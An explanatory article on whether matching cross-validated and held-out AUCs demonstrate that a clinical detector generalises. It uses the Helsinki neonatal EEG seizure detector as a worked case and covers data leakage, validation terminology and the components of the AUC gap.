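# Does a small AUC difference between training and validation cohorts show that a clinical detector generalises to new patients?

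## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

A clinical detector is a program that marks a medical condition or event in patient data, such as a seizure in an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Most detectors now learn from examples that clinicians have labelled, and such a detector can do very well on the patients it learned from and badly on others. Its developers therefore have to show that it generalises, meaning that it performs acceptably on a stated population of patients whose data they did not use to build it.

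Developers often compare two AUCs to show that a clinical detector generalises to new patients. The AUC, or area under the curve, measures how well a detector's scores separate cases with the condition from cases without it; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One AUC comes from the training patients by cross-validation, which scores each patient with a version of the detector that was not trained on that patient. The other comes from a separate group, the held-out cohort. If the two AUCs are close and a statistical test finds no significant difference, the developers conclude that the detector will work on new patients. *Validating an SVM-based neonatal seizure detection algorithm* (Tapani, Nevalainen and colleagues, 2022), for example, used this criterion for a detector of seizures in newborns. Whether the conclusion follows depends on what the two AUCs measure and who the new patients are.

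### Scores, thresholds and the AUC

A detector gives every case a score, which should be higher for cases that have the condition (positive cases) than for cases that do not (negative cases). A case may be a whole patient or, in a long recording, a single second of signal. Someone then chooses an operating threshold, the score above which the detector raises an alarm. Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that set off the alarm, and specificity is the share of negative cases that do not.

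Suppose three positive cases score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four negative cases score 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. With the threshold at 0.6, two of the three positive cases and one of the four negative cases set off the alarm, so sensitivity is 67% and specificity is 75%. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches all three positive cases, but two negative cases cause false alarms and specificity drops to 50%. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots this trade-off for every possible threshold, with sensitivity on the vertical axis and the false-alarm rate (1 minus specificity) on the horizontal axis. The AUC is the area under that curve.

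The same number comes out of a simple count. Pair every positive case with every negative case and check whether the positive case has the higher score:

| | Negative, 0.8 | Negative, 0.5 | Negative, 0.3 | Negative, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, 0.9 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Positive, 0.7 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Positive, 0.4 | no | no | yes | yes |

The positive case scores higher in 9 of the 12 pairs, so the AUC is 9/12, or 0.75. (A tie would count as half.) Adding up the area under the curve gives the same result, since each of the four negative cases contributes a strip 1/4 wide, and the strips are 1/3, 2/3, 1 and 1 high. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI to support medical decisions* (2024), a guidance paper on performance measures, also defines the AUC as the chance that a person with the event gets a higher estimate than a person without it.

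The AUC depends only on the order of the scores and uses no threshold. When there are few cases, each pair of a positive and a negative case also has a large effect on it. If the lowest-scoring positive case had scored 0.2 instead of 0.4, the AUC would have been 0.67.

### Cross-validation and the held-out cohort

A detector's AUC is too high when measured on the patients it was trained on, and the excess can be large when there are few patients. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, measured this by repeatedly drawing samples of between 200 and 10,000 patients from a trial of 20,207 injured people. On each sample they fitted a model to predict death within 28 days from four clinical predictors and ten columns of noise. The model's AUC on the whole trial population was 0.815. In small samples, the AUC on the training patients ranged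 from 0.7 to just under 1.

Cross-validation removes most of this optimism. The developers divide the training patients into groups, usually five or ten, train a temporary detector on all but one group, and use it to score the patients in the group they left out. They repeat this until they have scored every patient, then average the results.

When a detector uses recordings, its developers have to hold out whole patients for testing. One person's EEG yields hundreds of similar short segments, and according to *Epileptic seizure detection using CHB-MIT dataset*, EEG varies much more between people than within one person. If segments from the same patient are in both the training and test sets, the detector can score higher by recognising the patient. *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG* calls splitting by segment "segment-based holdout" and splitting by patient "subject-based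 holdout", and only the latter prevents this leak. The same problem occurs with electrocardiograms. In *Estimating blood pressure from the electrocardiogram*, splitting the data by record instead of by person inflated performance, because the model had learned patterns peculiar to individuals who were also in the test set.

A held-out cohort consists of patients whom the developers did not use at all in building the detector. Medical papers often call it the validation cohort, but in machine learning a "validation set" usually means data for tuning, such as choosing among candidate models or deciding how complex a model may become. An AUC on tuning data is a development result, because the developers picked the version that did best on that data. In *Inconsistency in the use of the term “validation”*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2020) reviewed 201 papers on deep learning for medical images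 and found that 118 used the word for tuning alone, 74 for testing alone and 9 for both.

Several bodies have tried to clear up what "validation" means. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, a reporting guideline for prediction studies, prefer "evaluation data" and want no participant to appear in both the training and the evaluation data. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, reserves "validation" for evidence that a device meets the requirements of its intended use. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), it asks companies not to use the word for training and tuning. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that this guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency listed finishing it among its top priorities for the next twelve months.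 *AI and Machine Learning Terminology in Medicine, Psychology, and Social Sciences* recommends naming the kind of validation, for example "5-fold cross-validation" or "external validation". A reader of any given paper mainly needs to know whether the developers changed the detector after seeing its results on the validation cohort.

### Which new patients?

"New patients" can mean more people like the training patients, from the same hospital and years. Cross-validation directly tests performance on this group. The result matters mainly to the developers, who need to know how much their first estimates overstated performance (de Hond, Shah and colleagues, 2023, *Perspectives on validation of clinical predictive algorithms*).

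The phrase can also mean patients who will arrive at that hospital later, when treatments and the mix of referrals may have changed. Clinicians who plan to use the detector there need evidence about these patients, which developers get by testing on a later cohort. *Temporal External Validation of a Customized Fetal Body Mass Index Percentile Model* is a typical example, though its model assesses newborns' nutrition and is not a detector. The researchers built the model on a cohort of 7,864 from 2002 to 2021 and tested it on 4,441 from 2022 to 2025, all at one referral centre. They state that its performance in other populations has not been established.

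Manufacturers and insurers usually use "generalise" in a wider sense that includes patients at other hospitals, often with other equipment. A new cohort from the original hospital cannot show whether a detector generalises in this sense. Kernbach and Staartjes (2020) point out in their guide for clinicians, *Machine learning-based clinical prediction modeling*, that such a cohort will reveal overfitting, in which a model learns chance features of its training patients. It will not reveal centre bias, which comes from one hospital's own treatment protocols, surgical techniques and level of experience. De Hond and colleagues also consider changes of clinical context, such as a move from adults to children, where the underlying relationships may differ so much that each group needs its own algorithm.

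The claim that a detector generalises is incomplete until its developers name the population it applies to. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues expect a model's performance to vary between places and over time, and conclude that nobody can prove a model is always valid.

### The inference as a chain of four steps

In these terms, the inference from "no significant difference in AUC" to "will work on new patients" has four steps, all of which must hold.

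1. Each AUC measures what the developers take it to measure. The cross-validated AUC describes a set of temporary detectors, while the held-out AUC describes the finished one. Either figure may be an average of AUCs within single patients or one AUC over everybody's data, and these can differ.

2. The test could have detected a loss that matters. A test on a small cohort may find no significant difference simply because it would have missed a large one. Statisticians have a tool for the opposite burden of proof, the equivalence test, which starts from the assumption that the loss is unacceptable.

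3. Equal AUC means equal usefulness. On the ward the detector runs at one threshold, and the AUC contains no threshold. Two equal AUCs may also be equally poor: a detector that scores 0.60 in both cohorts shows no loss at all and still ranks four pairs in ten the wrong way round.

4. The held-out patients stand for the patients to come. If the claim concerns other hospitals, a held-out cohort from the developers' own hospital is a sample from the wrong population, however large it is.

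### How guides teach the inference, and the case for it

This reasoning also appears in teaching texts. Kernbach and Staartjes tell clinicians that comparable discrimination and calibration at external validation may confirm that a model generalises, and that it may then be safe to release. The AUC measures discrimination. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies, so about 15 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 15% should have the event. Their condition is stricter than common practice because it requires an external cohort and comparable calibration, which a comparison of AUCs does not test.

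Alkan, Sivangi and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, apply this reasoning to a tool that estimates the risk that a first episode of psychosis will not remit. Its AUC was 0.74 in ten-fold cross-validation and 0.73 in patients from other sites, which they describe as "confirming the model's generalisability". The passage gives no interval for either figure, so a reader cannot tell how large a drop in AUC the data would allow. An AUC of 0.73 also means that the tool wrongly ranks about one in four pairs of patients with different outcomes, so its performance at the other sites was moderate. Alkan and colleagues then discuss calibration and warn that measures like the AUC do not fully capture clinical usefulness.

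There are still good reasons for the practice. Patients are often scarce, experts have to label the recordings by hand, and a large independent cohort takes time and money that many research groups lack. Such a group can usually run the finished detector only once, on a few dozen further patients. Kernbach and Staartjes define the amount of overfitting as the gap between training and test performance. A test result equal to the training result or slightly worse is normal, and a much worse one is a warning. At the extreme, a program memorises its training patients, classifies them almost perfectly, and does no better than chance on anyone else.

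Even a small validation cohort will expose a detector that learned only noise. By the usual formula for rank statistics, the AUC of a detector that works at chance level has a standard error of about 0.09 on 20 positive and 20 negative patients, so it would exceed 0.75 less than one time in a hundred. Developers who see an AUC of 0.95 in cross-validation and 0.93 on those 40 patients can safely rule out that the detector learned only noise.

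Clean cross-validation would catch a memorising program too, since the program would fail on every group left out. The held-out cohort adds most when the cross-validation went wrong. The developers may have put segments from one patient in both the training and test folds. They may have chosen the input features using data from all the patients, before splitting it. Or they may have tried so many settings that the best one suits the training patients by luck. These mistakes raise the cross-validated AUC but cannot raise the AUC on patients whom the developers kept aside throughout. A close match between the two is therefore decent evidence that no gross error of this kind occurred, and the comparison takes little work.

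The defence is weaker when developers split the held-out cohort from an already small data set. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues advise against this because it leaves too few patients to build the model well and too few to test it. When they split samples of 200 patients into 140 for development and 60 for testing, the test AUC varied widely and tended to fall below the model's AUC in the full population. Even a separately collected cohort guards only against gross failure. Data from 40 patients can rule out an AUC of 0.5 but cannot reliably distinguish a true AUC of 0.95 from one of 0.88.

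## A worked case: the Helsinki neonatal seizure detector

Between one and five of every 1,000 newborns have epileptic seizures, according to *Public defence in Biomedical Engineering, M.Sc. (Tech) Karoliina Tapani*, Aalto University's announcement of the thesis in which Tapani developed this detector. O'Shea, Lightbody and colleagues (2021) report in *Neonatal seizure detection from raw multi-channel EEG using a fully convolutional architecture* that about two thirds of the seizures cause no visible signs, and that staff who rely on visible signs alone may recognise as few as one seizure in ten. An EEG shows the rest, but reading one takes special training, and few intensive care units have a trained reader at every hour. A program that reads the EEG continuously could fill the gap if it works on babies who were not in its training data.

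### How the detector works

The detector that Tapani and colleagues tested cuts each EEG channel (the voltage between two electrodes) into 16-second epochs and reduces each epoch to 22 numbers that summarise the signal. A support vector machine (SVM), which learns the boundary that best separates two classes of examples, turns those numbers into a score. The detector smooths the scores over time, takes the highest score across the channels and marks a seizure wherever the result exceeds the operating threshold. It then lengthens each mark slightly.

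For the 2022 study, the developers added a safeguard because they expected the new recordings to differ from the old ones. If an epoch lies too far from its nearest neighbours in the training data, or its amplitude is too high, the detector labels it "no seizure" whatever the SVM's score. This avoids false alarms on strange signals, but the detector will also miss real seizures unlike those in the training data. The developers set the distance limit, amplitude limit and operating threshold on the training data, choosing the values that gave the best agreement with the human experts.

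### Two cohorts from one hospital

*A dataset of neonatal EEG recordings with seizure annotations* (Stevenson, Tapani and colleagues, 2019) describes the training cohort of 79 newborns at Helsinki University Hospital, whose doctors had ordered an EEG because they suspected seizures. Three experts marked the seizures independently. All three found seizures in 39 babies, none found any in 22, and they disagreed about the other 18. The held-out cohort came from the same hospital but a different kind of monitoring.

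| | Training cohort | Held-out cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Babies | 79 | 28 |
| Babies with seizures, by expert consensus | 39 | 24 |
| Years of recording | 2010–2014 | 2011–2016 |
| Electrodes | 19, in a cap | 4 needles |
| Median recording length | 74 minutes | 77 hours 50 minutes |
| Total recording | about 112 hours | 2,080 hours |
| Causes | mixed, including oxygen deprivation, stroke and meningitis | stroke in 25 babies (89%), oxygen deprivation in 3 |
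| Experts marking seizures | 3 | 2 |

These differences change the detector's input. Stevenson and colleagues point out that technicians made the short recordings when a seizure was likely, so seizures take up a larger share of them than of recordings that last days. A three-day recording also continues into the baby's recovery, when normal sleep patterns return, and the short recordings rarely contain these. Four electrodes give three channels instead of the full cap's 18, and a seizure may start far from all four electrodes.

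Both cohorts came from the same intensive care unit and were recorded with the same make of EEG monitor, and Sampsa Vanhatalo, one of the developers, marked seizures in both. The recording years overlap, so the held-out babies are not a later group of patients. The test therefore covers a new recording set-up and a new mix of illnesses, but not another hospital.

### The rule and the results

Tapani and colleagues ran ten-fold cross-validation on the 79 training babies and then applied the finished detector to the 28 others. For each baby with seizures, they compared the detector's output with the expert consensus second by second, which gave one AUC per baby. They then compared the two sets of AUCs with a Mann-Whitney U test, which uses ranks to test whether values in one group tend to be larger than those in the other. They decided in advance that if the AUC difference was not significant,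 "the SDA [seizure detection algorithm] generalizes on unseen data". They interpret a non-significant result as meaning that the detector generalises to a larger population of newborns.

| Measure | Training cohort, cross-validated | Held-out cohort | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median per-patient AUC | 0.986 | 0.960 | not significant |
| Median sensitivity | 0.784 | 0.605 | significant |
| Median specificity | 0.996 | 0.998 | not significant |
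| Pooled AUC | 0.955 | 0.967 | no test |
| Share of seizures detected, pooled | 0.685 | 0.761 | no test |
| False detections per hour, pooled | 1.967 | 0.357 | no test |

The detector generalises by the rule, and Tapani and colleagues say that it does. But their table contains a good deal of evidence that it behaved differently on the new babies.

The AUC fell from 0.986 to 0.960, which means the share of pairs of seizure and non-seizure seconds within a baby that the detector orders wrongly nearly tripled, from 1.4% to 4.0%. The drop of 0.026 looks small because both values are close to 1. Tapani and colleagues report the test only as p > 0.05, with no confidence interval for the difference, so a reader cannot tell how much larger the true loss might be.

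In the same study, the developers report a much smaller difference as significant. The median AUC in cross-validation dropped from 0.992 to 0.986 when they added the safeguard against unfamiliar signals. They could detect this drop because they compared each baby with itself, with and without the safeguard, so the variation between babies cancelled out. The comparison of cohorts involves different babies, whose AUCs vary a lot (the middle half of the training babies ranged from 0.908 to 0.995). With 39 values in one cohort and 24 in the other, a rank test can easily miss a moderate loss.

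Sensitivity fell too, and this fall was significant. The detector caught 78% of seizure time in the median training baby and 60% in the median held-out baby. Tapani and colleagues correctly call the change a decrease in their text but mistakenly call it an increase in the note under their table. In their methods section, they also state the rule more broadly, requiring no significant difference in "these measures". Under that wording the detector would have failed. It passed because the developers had made the AUC their primary measure, and an AUC can hold steady while sensitivity at a fixed threshold drops.

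The pooled figures favour the detector. Tapani and colleagues calculated them by joining all the recordings in each cohort end to end, which includes the babies without seizures. From the training cohort to the held-out cohort, the pooled AUC rose slightly, and false detections fell from about one every half hour to about one every three hours. The researchers did not test whether the pooled figures differed significantly between cohorts, but the 95% intervals for false detections (0.96 to 3.48 per hour in training, 0.17 to 0.69 in the held-out cohort) do not overlap.

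On the new cohort, the detector raised far fewer false alarms and missed more seizure time. Part of the reason may be the safeguard, which silences the detector on unfamiliar signals. The number of channels may also matter, because the detector uses the highest score across channels, and 18 channels offer more chances of a high score than three do. Tapani and colleagues did not separate these causes. A hospital that expected the detector to behave as it did in cross-validation would have seen different behaviour, though it might have preferred it.

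### The babies without an AUC

A per-patient AUC requires both seizure and non-seizure seconds from the same baby, so the primary comparison left out the 40 of 79 training babies and 4 of 28 held-out babies who never had a seizure. The abstract gives n = 28 for the test, but only 24 held-out babies could contribute an AUC.

The median per-patient AUC, the study's primary measure, leaves out babies without seizures, but the detector's errors on them matter on the ward. Stevenson and colleagues note that doctors treat newborn seizures aggressively, with one drug after another, so a false report of seizures could expose a baby to drugs it does not need. The detector marked at least one seizure in all 28 held-out babies, including the four in whom the expert consensus found none. Four babies are too few to estimate how often the detector would clear a seizure-free baby. With none of the four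 cleared correctly, an exact 95% interval for that share runs from 0% to 60%. Still, these four are the study's only evidence on that question, and the detector could have marked seizures in them around the clock without changing the primary measure.

Specificity covers every baby, but it is measured per second, so even a small error rate can add up over a recording. At a specificity of 0.998, a recording of median length would still have around nine minutes of false marks. The detector's marks had a median length of 44 seconds, so nine minutes would amount to about a dozen false seizures in a baby who had none.

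The detector also miscounted seizures, marking 2,313 across the held-out cohort where the experts marked 1,362. Tapani and colleagues attribute most of the excess to the detector splitting long seizures into several marks, but they add that a considerable proportion of the marks fell where the experts saw no seizure. The detector also marked too little seizure time, with a median of 28 minutes per baby with seizures against the experts' 42. Doctors would therefore overestimate how sick a baby was if they relied on the detector's seizure count, and underestimate it if they relied on the minutes.

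### Agreement with experts and clinical measures

Tapani and colleagues write that the AUC cannot show whether a detector's marks are "good enough", especially when the experts disagree with each other, and they ran two further sets of checks.

In the first test, the developers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.792 between the two experts, 0.591 between the detector and the first expert, and 0.703 between the detector and the second. Both of the detector's values were below the experts' by more than resampling error could explain, and the developers concluded that the detector was inferior to a human expert. They said so in the abstract, right after stating that performance was consistent.

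The experts' consensus, which served as the reference standard, agreed almost perfectly with the second expert (kappa 0.982) and much less with the first (0.805). The consensus in the held-out cohort was therefore close to the second expert's reading, and the held-out AUC might have been quite different if it had been computed against the first expert's.

The second set of checks tested whether a doctor would reach the same decisions from the detector's marks as from the experts'. Tapani and colleagues defined a treatment target as a two-hour period with two 30-second seizures or three minutes of seizure in total. The detector flagged 151 of 181 such periods (83%) and wrongly flagged 103 of the other 819 (13%). They describe this as similar to the agreement between experts, whose corresponding figures were 89% and 3%. That is fair for the periods caught but generous for the false flags, since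 the detector's rate was about four times as high and about two in five of its flags were wrong.

The detector did better over whole recordings. A total of more than 45 minutes of seizure is associated with poor development later. The detector identified 11 of the 13 babies above that threshold and wrongly flagged none of the other 15. It also identified 11 of the 14 babies with more than 13 minutes of seizure in their worst hour, again with no false positives. The false detections in the four seizure-free babies therefore never put them above either threshold.

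The developers also trained a comparison detector on the same data, using their own implementation of the features from an established detector by Temko and colleagues. On the held-out babies, its median AUC was 0.918, against 0.960 for the Helsinki detector. This difference was statistically significant, and it is arguably the most secure AUC result in the study, because both detectors were tested on the same 24 babies and any peculiarity of the cohort affected them both.

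### Retraining on ten of the held-out babies

Tapani and colleagues then moved the first 10 held-out babies into the training data and kept the other 18, of whom 14 had seizures, for a final test. They drew as many epochs from the 10 babies as were in the original training set, then used every second epoch from each source. This kept the training set about the same size, but half of it now came from long, four-electrode recordings. They took the new non-seizure epochs only from the second half of each recording, because most false detections in the held-out cohort had occurred there. The results on that cohort therefore influenced the new detector slightly, so the last 18 babies may not have been a fully independent test.

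| Measure on the remaining 18 babies | Original detector | Retrained detector |
|---|---|---|
| Median per-patient AUC | 0.965 | 0.976 |
| Median sensitivity | 0.519 | 0.648 |
| Median specificity | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| Pooled AUC | 0.964 | 0.974 |
| False detections per hour, pooled | 0.414 | 0.332 |

The first four changes were significant, but the fall in false detections was not. Cross-validation results on the original 79 babies hardly changed, apart from a slight loss of specificity.

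This result casts some doubt on the claim that the detector had already generalised. Including ten babies from the new setting raised the median sensitivity by 13 points, although the amount of training data stayed the same, so the original training data evidently lacked something that the new recordings contained. The improvement shows that the detector had lost some performance in the new setting that better training data could recover. It does not by itself prove that the original detector was unacceptable, because almost any detector improves when trained on data that resemble its test data. The AUC gain of 0.011 was less than half the drop that the primary test had found non-significant. The gain reached significance because the developers again compared two versions of the detector on the same babies.

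After retraining, the developers also changed their assessment of the detector's agreement with experts from inferior to non-inferior, although the kappa gap had barely narrowed, from 0.084 to 0.077. Others may not have counted this as reaching expert level. *Scaling convolutional neural networks achieves expert-level seizure detection in neonatal EEG* (2024) presents a larger detector, trained on more than 50,000 hours of EEG, and calls its expert-level equivalence on completely unseen data "a first in this field".

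### How far the evidence reaches

The study gives good evidence for the limited claim that the detector ranks seizure seconds above other seconds very well in Helsinki newborns who have seizures, mostly from stroke, even with four electrodes and three days of recording. This performance rules out the possibility that the detector merely memorised its training data. The test was also harder than the usual one of holding out part of a single cohort, because the electrodes, recording length and illnesses all differed from those in the training cohort.

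Those same changes make the AUC difference hard to interpret. Tapani and colleagues note that babies with stroke do not show the long flat stretches of EEG seen after severe oxygen deprivation. If recordings with those stretches are harder to read, the held-out cohort was easier, and a detector that had lost some of its ability could still score about as well there. The two AUCs also come from different programs, the temporary detectors and the finished one, as in any such comparison. The developers published both kinds for an earlier version as *Trained SVMs* (2018). Tapani and colleagues did not state what fall in AUC they would have considered too large, so their test could not show that the loss was acceptable.

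The largest gap concerns other hospitals, which the rule's "larger population of neonates" would seem to include. O'Shea and colleagues had already tested an earlier version of the Helsinki detector, without the new safeguard, on 834 hours of EEG from 18 newborns in Cork, Ireland. Its AUC there was 0.894, against 0.955 in cross-validation at Helsinki. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the Helsinki one pools all the babies and the Cork one appears to be an average over babies. The Cork babies also all had seizures after oxygen deprivation, and their recordings began on average within 17 hours of birth, whereas the median Helsinki baby was three days old. O'Shea and colleagues attribute the drop to such differences and consider the result acceptable. The AUC of their own detector, which they trained in Cork, also fell when they tested it on the Helsinki data, from 0.985 to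 0.956.

More recent evidence is more favourable but less precise. TU Ilmenau's *Validation of an Automated Seizure Detection Procedure for Multi-Channel Neonatal EEG* (2025) summarises a test of an earlier published detector, adapted in Python and again using an SVM trained on other babies' data. On 23 newborns recorded with nine electrodes, the detector's marks agreed strongly with the experts' "for most patients". The summary gives no figure for the loss of performance relative to the original setting.

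Aalto University reports that ANT Neuro, a Dutch company, has built the detector's algorithm into its commercial seizure-detection software, and that clinical trials are still needed to establish the algorithm's clinical value.

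## What cross-validation and a held-out cohort each measure

The Helsinki comparison, like every comparison of this kind, compared the AUC of temporary detectors with that of the finished detector. Developers discard the temporary detectors after scoring. The cross-validation AUC therefore describes the training procedure, and the held-out AUC describes the one detector that the procedure produced.

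### The training procedure and the finished detector

If developers collected a thousand training cohorts of equal size from one population and ran the same training procedure on each, they would get a thousand detectors, some better than others because of who happened to be in each cohort. Researchers comparing training procedures want to know how good these detectors are on average, while a hospital buying one wants to know how good that particular detector is.

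Cross-validation mostly measures how well a modelling method performs on average, rather than how well one particular fitted model performs. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) proved this in *Cross-validation* for the prediction error of ordinary linear regression with normally distributed noise. In that setting, the coefficients, which make up the model, are statistically independent of the residuals, which are the part of the outcomes the model fails to explain. For a given set of predictor values, the model's true error on new patients depends only on the coefficients, and the cross-validated error depends only on the residuals. The cross-validated error therefore doesn't show whether this particular model is better or worse than average for the method. Bates and colleagues point out that developers could even use the cross-validation result from another data set with the same predictor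 values and freshly drawn outcomes, and it would estimate their own model's error just as well.

This result probably holds less strictly for clinical detectors, which are not linear regressions. In simulations with logistic regression, which predicts yes-or-no outcomes, Bates and colleagues found a small positive correlation between the cross-validated error and the fitted model's true error. They also found a weak relationship between the two for procedures that penalise large coefficients, as support vector machines do.

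*Scientific knowledge is possible with small-sample classification* (2013) gives an example using gene measurements on breast tumours from 295 patients, 115 with a good prognosis and 180 with a poor one. The researchers drew 50 patients at random, trained a classifier on them, estimated its error by cross-validation, and took its error on the other 245 as the true error. Over 10,000 repetitions, the estimated errors had almost no relation to the true ones.

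A held-out cohort tests the finished detector itself, so it can expose an unlucky training run that cross-validation would miss. But held-out cohorts are usually small, which makes their AUC estimates noisy. In *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance*, Pan, Yu and colleagues (2025) simulated both options on random splits of one data set. They estimated the true AUC of the model fitted to one particular training part in two ways, from its AUC on the matching test part and from the average AUC over 40 random splits. The average was closer to the true AUC when the test part was small. The AUC on the single test part was closer when that part was large, because the training parts were then small and the models differed a lot from one another.

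Pan and colleagues conclude that developers should combine the cross-validated and held-out AUCs. The simpler of their two methods averages the figures, weighting each by its precision. In an invented example, a detector has a held-out AUC of 0.80 (standard error 0.06) and a cross-validated AUC of 0.86, and the true AUCs of detectors built by the same procedure typically vary by 0.03. The cross-validated figure gets four times the weight, so the combined estimate is 0.85. With a few dozen held-out patients, this uses the data better than testing whether 0.80 and 0.86 differ. But the method assumes that the two sets of patients were split at random from one population, which was not true of the Helsinki cohorts and is never true of a test at another hospital.

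### Four parts of the observed gap

The difference between a cross-validated and a held-out AUC can be written as an exact sum. Let *a* be the average true AUC of the temporary detectors on the population that supplied the training cohort. Let *b* be the true AUC of the finished detector on that same population, and *c* its true AUC on the population that supplied the held-out cohort. Then

cross-validated AUC − held-out AUC = optimism + (*a* − *b*) + (*b* − *c*) + chance

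- Optimism is the amount by which a flawed cross-validation overstates *a*, for example because the same patient is in the training and test folds. It is zero if the developers made no such mistake.
- The term *a* − *b* is usually negative, since the finished detector learned from more patients. In one simulation by Bates and colleagues, with 100 patients and 20 predictors, the cross-validated error averaged 30.4% and the true error of models fitted to all 100 averaged 28.7%. This term also contains the luck of the one final training run.
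- The term *b* − *c* is the real change between populations, which most readers take the whole gap to be. It is positive when the detector does worse on the new population, and negative when the new patients are easier to tell apart.
- Chance covers the accidents of who was in each cohort.

The parts of the AUC difference have different signs, so they can cancel. In each of the three invented studies below, the cross-validated and held-out AUCs are both 0.90. To keep the arithmetic short, all the chance error is in the held-out cohort.

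| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism | 0.00 | +0.05 | 0.00 |
| Fewer training patients (*a* − *b*) | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Change of population (*b* − *c*) | 0.00 | −0.04 | +0.05 |
| Chance | +0.01 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Observed gap | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Finished detector's true AUC, training population | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Finished detector's true AUC, held-out population | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

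The developers in Study 1 are right to say that their detector generalises. In Study 2, a leak inflated the cross-validated AUC, and the held-out patients happened to be easier to classify. A hospital that expects an AUC of 0.90 on patients like the training cohort will get 0.86. In Study 3, the detector's AUC fell by 0.05 in the new population. This loss did not show in the published figures because the temporary detectors were trained on too few patients to show how well the final detector performed on the original population, and because the held-out sample was favourable by chance. All three studies published identical figures, so a reader needs other evidence to judge how much each of these effects contributed.

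### Leaks that inflate the cross-validated AUC

The best-measured source of optimistic performance estimates is splitting data by recording instead of by patient. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) explains the mechanism with four imaginary people and a detector that uses walking speed to identify Parkinson's disease. Two are healthy and walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second. Two are ill and walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Speed is a poor guide here, so a detector tested on a new person is right about half the time. But if each person supplies ten records and the developers split the records at random, the same people appear in both training and testing. The detector then scores 100% by recognising each person's speed, for example by learning that the person who walks at 0.4 is healthy.

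They then measured the effect using 10,299 records of phone sensor data, each 2.56 seconds long, from 30 people doing six activities, such as walking or climbing stairs. They used a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) to identify the activity. When records were split at random, the error was about 2%, even with data from only two people. When whole people were held out, the error was 27% with two people and 9% with 30. Using more folds left more people in the training set, and the error levelled off at around 7%. The random split therefore understated the error on new people by a factor of roughly 3 to 14.

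Because activity recognition differs from diagnosis, Saeb and colleagues also simulated a disease in 4 to 32 people with 100 records each. They compared each method's estimated error with the error on ten simulated people left out of both methods. Splitting by person gave estimates close to that error, while splitting by record gave estimates far below it, especially when there were few people and they differed a lot from each other.

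A held-out set cannot reveal such a leak if the developers built it in the same way, by setting aside random recordings from the same patients. The leak then inflates both AUCs by a similar amount, and the small gap between them looks like evidence that the detector generalises.

Little argued in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* that splitting by patient does not fix the underlying problem, which is confounding between who people are and whether they are ill. If all the ill patients in a cohort came from a ward with one make of sensor, for example, a detector could learn to recognise the sensor instead of the illness. It would do well in a properly run patient-wise cross-validation but fail where the sensors differ.

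Pale, Teijeiro and Atienza (2023), in *Importance of methodological choices in data manipulation for validating epileptic seizure detection*, compared personalised detectors, trained on a patient's own data, with generalised detectors, trained on other patients' data. They used the CHB-MIT recordings, 983 hours of EEG from young patients with drug-resistant epilepsy. In a balanced subset of the data, the personalised detectors caught nearly every seizure, and the generalised ones performed worse on average. A personalised result can be valid if the device will be trained on each new patient's data before use, but it doesn't show how the device performs on a patient it wasn't trained on. Pale and colleagues add that tests of personalised detectors are often unrealistic too, because the usual method leaves out one seizure and trains on all the others, including later ones that a device worn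 by a patient could not have recorded yet.

EPFL's *SzCORE framework for validation of epileptic seizure detection algorithms* sets rules for separating training data from test data. Detectors meant for any patient must be trained and tested on different patients, and personalised detectors may train only on data recorded before the test data. The framework treats cross-validation as a fair way to compare algorithms during development. It calls for large independent data sets to measure performance in real use, and notes that the field lacks them.

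Recent studies that split data by patient can still overestimate performance. Kartali, Machidon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Detection of Epileptic Seizures from EEG*, ran ten-fold cross-validation on the CHB-MIT data with strict separation of patients. They note that two of the numbered cases are the same child, recorded a year and a half apart, so splitting by case number can put that child in both the training and test sets. They also note that earlier studies excluded the four patients on whom the detector in this paper performed worst, which raises the average score with no change to the detector.

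The main result, a sensitivity of 78% with 1.59 false alarms per hour, was obtained by choosing each patient's operating threshold using that patient's own labelled recordings. New patients have no labelled recordings, so these figures probably overstate how well the detector would perform on them. AUC calculated within a single patient would avoid this particular problem because it uses no threshold.

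A less obvious leak occurs when developers choose input features using the whole cohort before cross-validation. Radiomics, which extracts numerical features from medical scans, is prone to this because one scan can yield hundreds of features. With that many features and few patients, some will match the diagnosis by chance. Selecting features with the test patients included favours those that happen to match the test patients' diagnoses. The correct method repeats the selection in each fold, using only the training patients. In *Measuring bias when using cross-validation in radiomics*, Demircioğlu compared the two methods on ten public data sets and found that the wrong one raised the AUC by up to 0.15, with a larger bias in data sets with more features per patient. Demircioğlu estimates that 10–15% of the radiomics studies that rely on cross-validation alone make this mistake.

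An earlier paper, *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* (2019), ran simulations on pure noise, on which no classifier can beat chance. Performance estimates were too high only when the validation method let training and test data mix. They stayed at chance, however small the sample, with a plain train/test split and with nested cross-validation, which makes all its choices inside the training part of each fold. Small cohorts do not inflate performance estimates on their own, but they make the inflation from each validation mistake larger.

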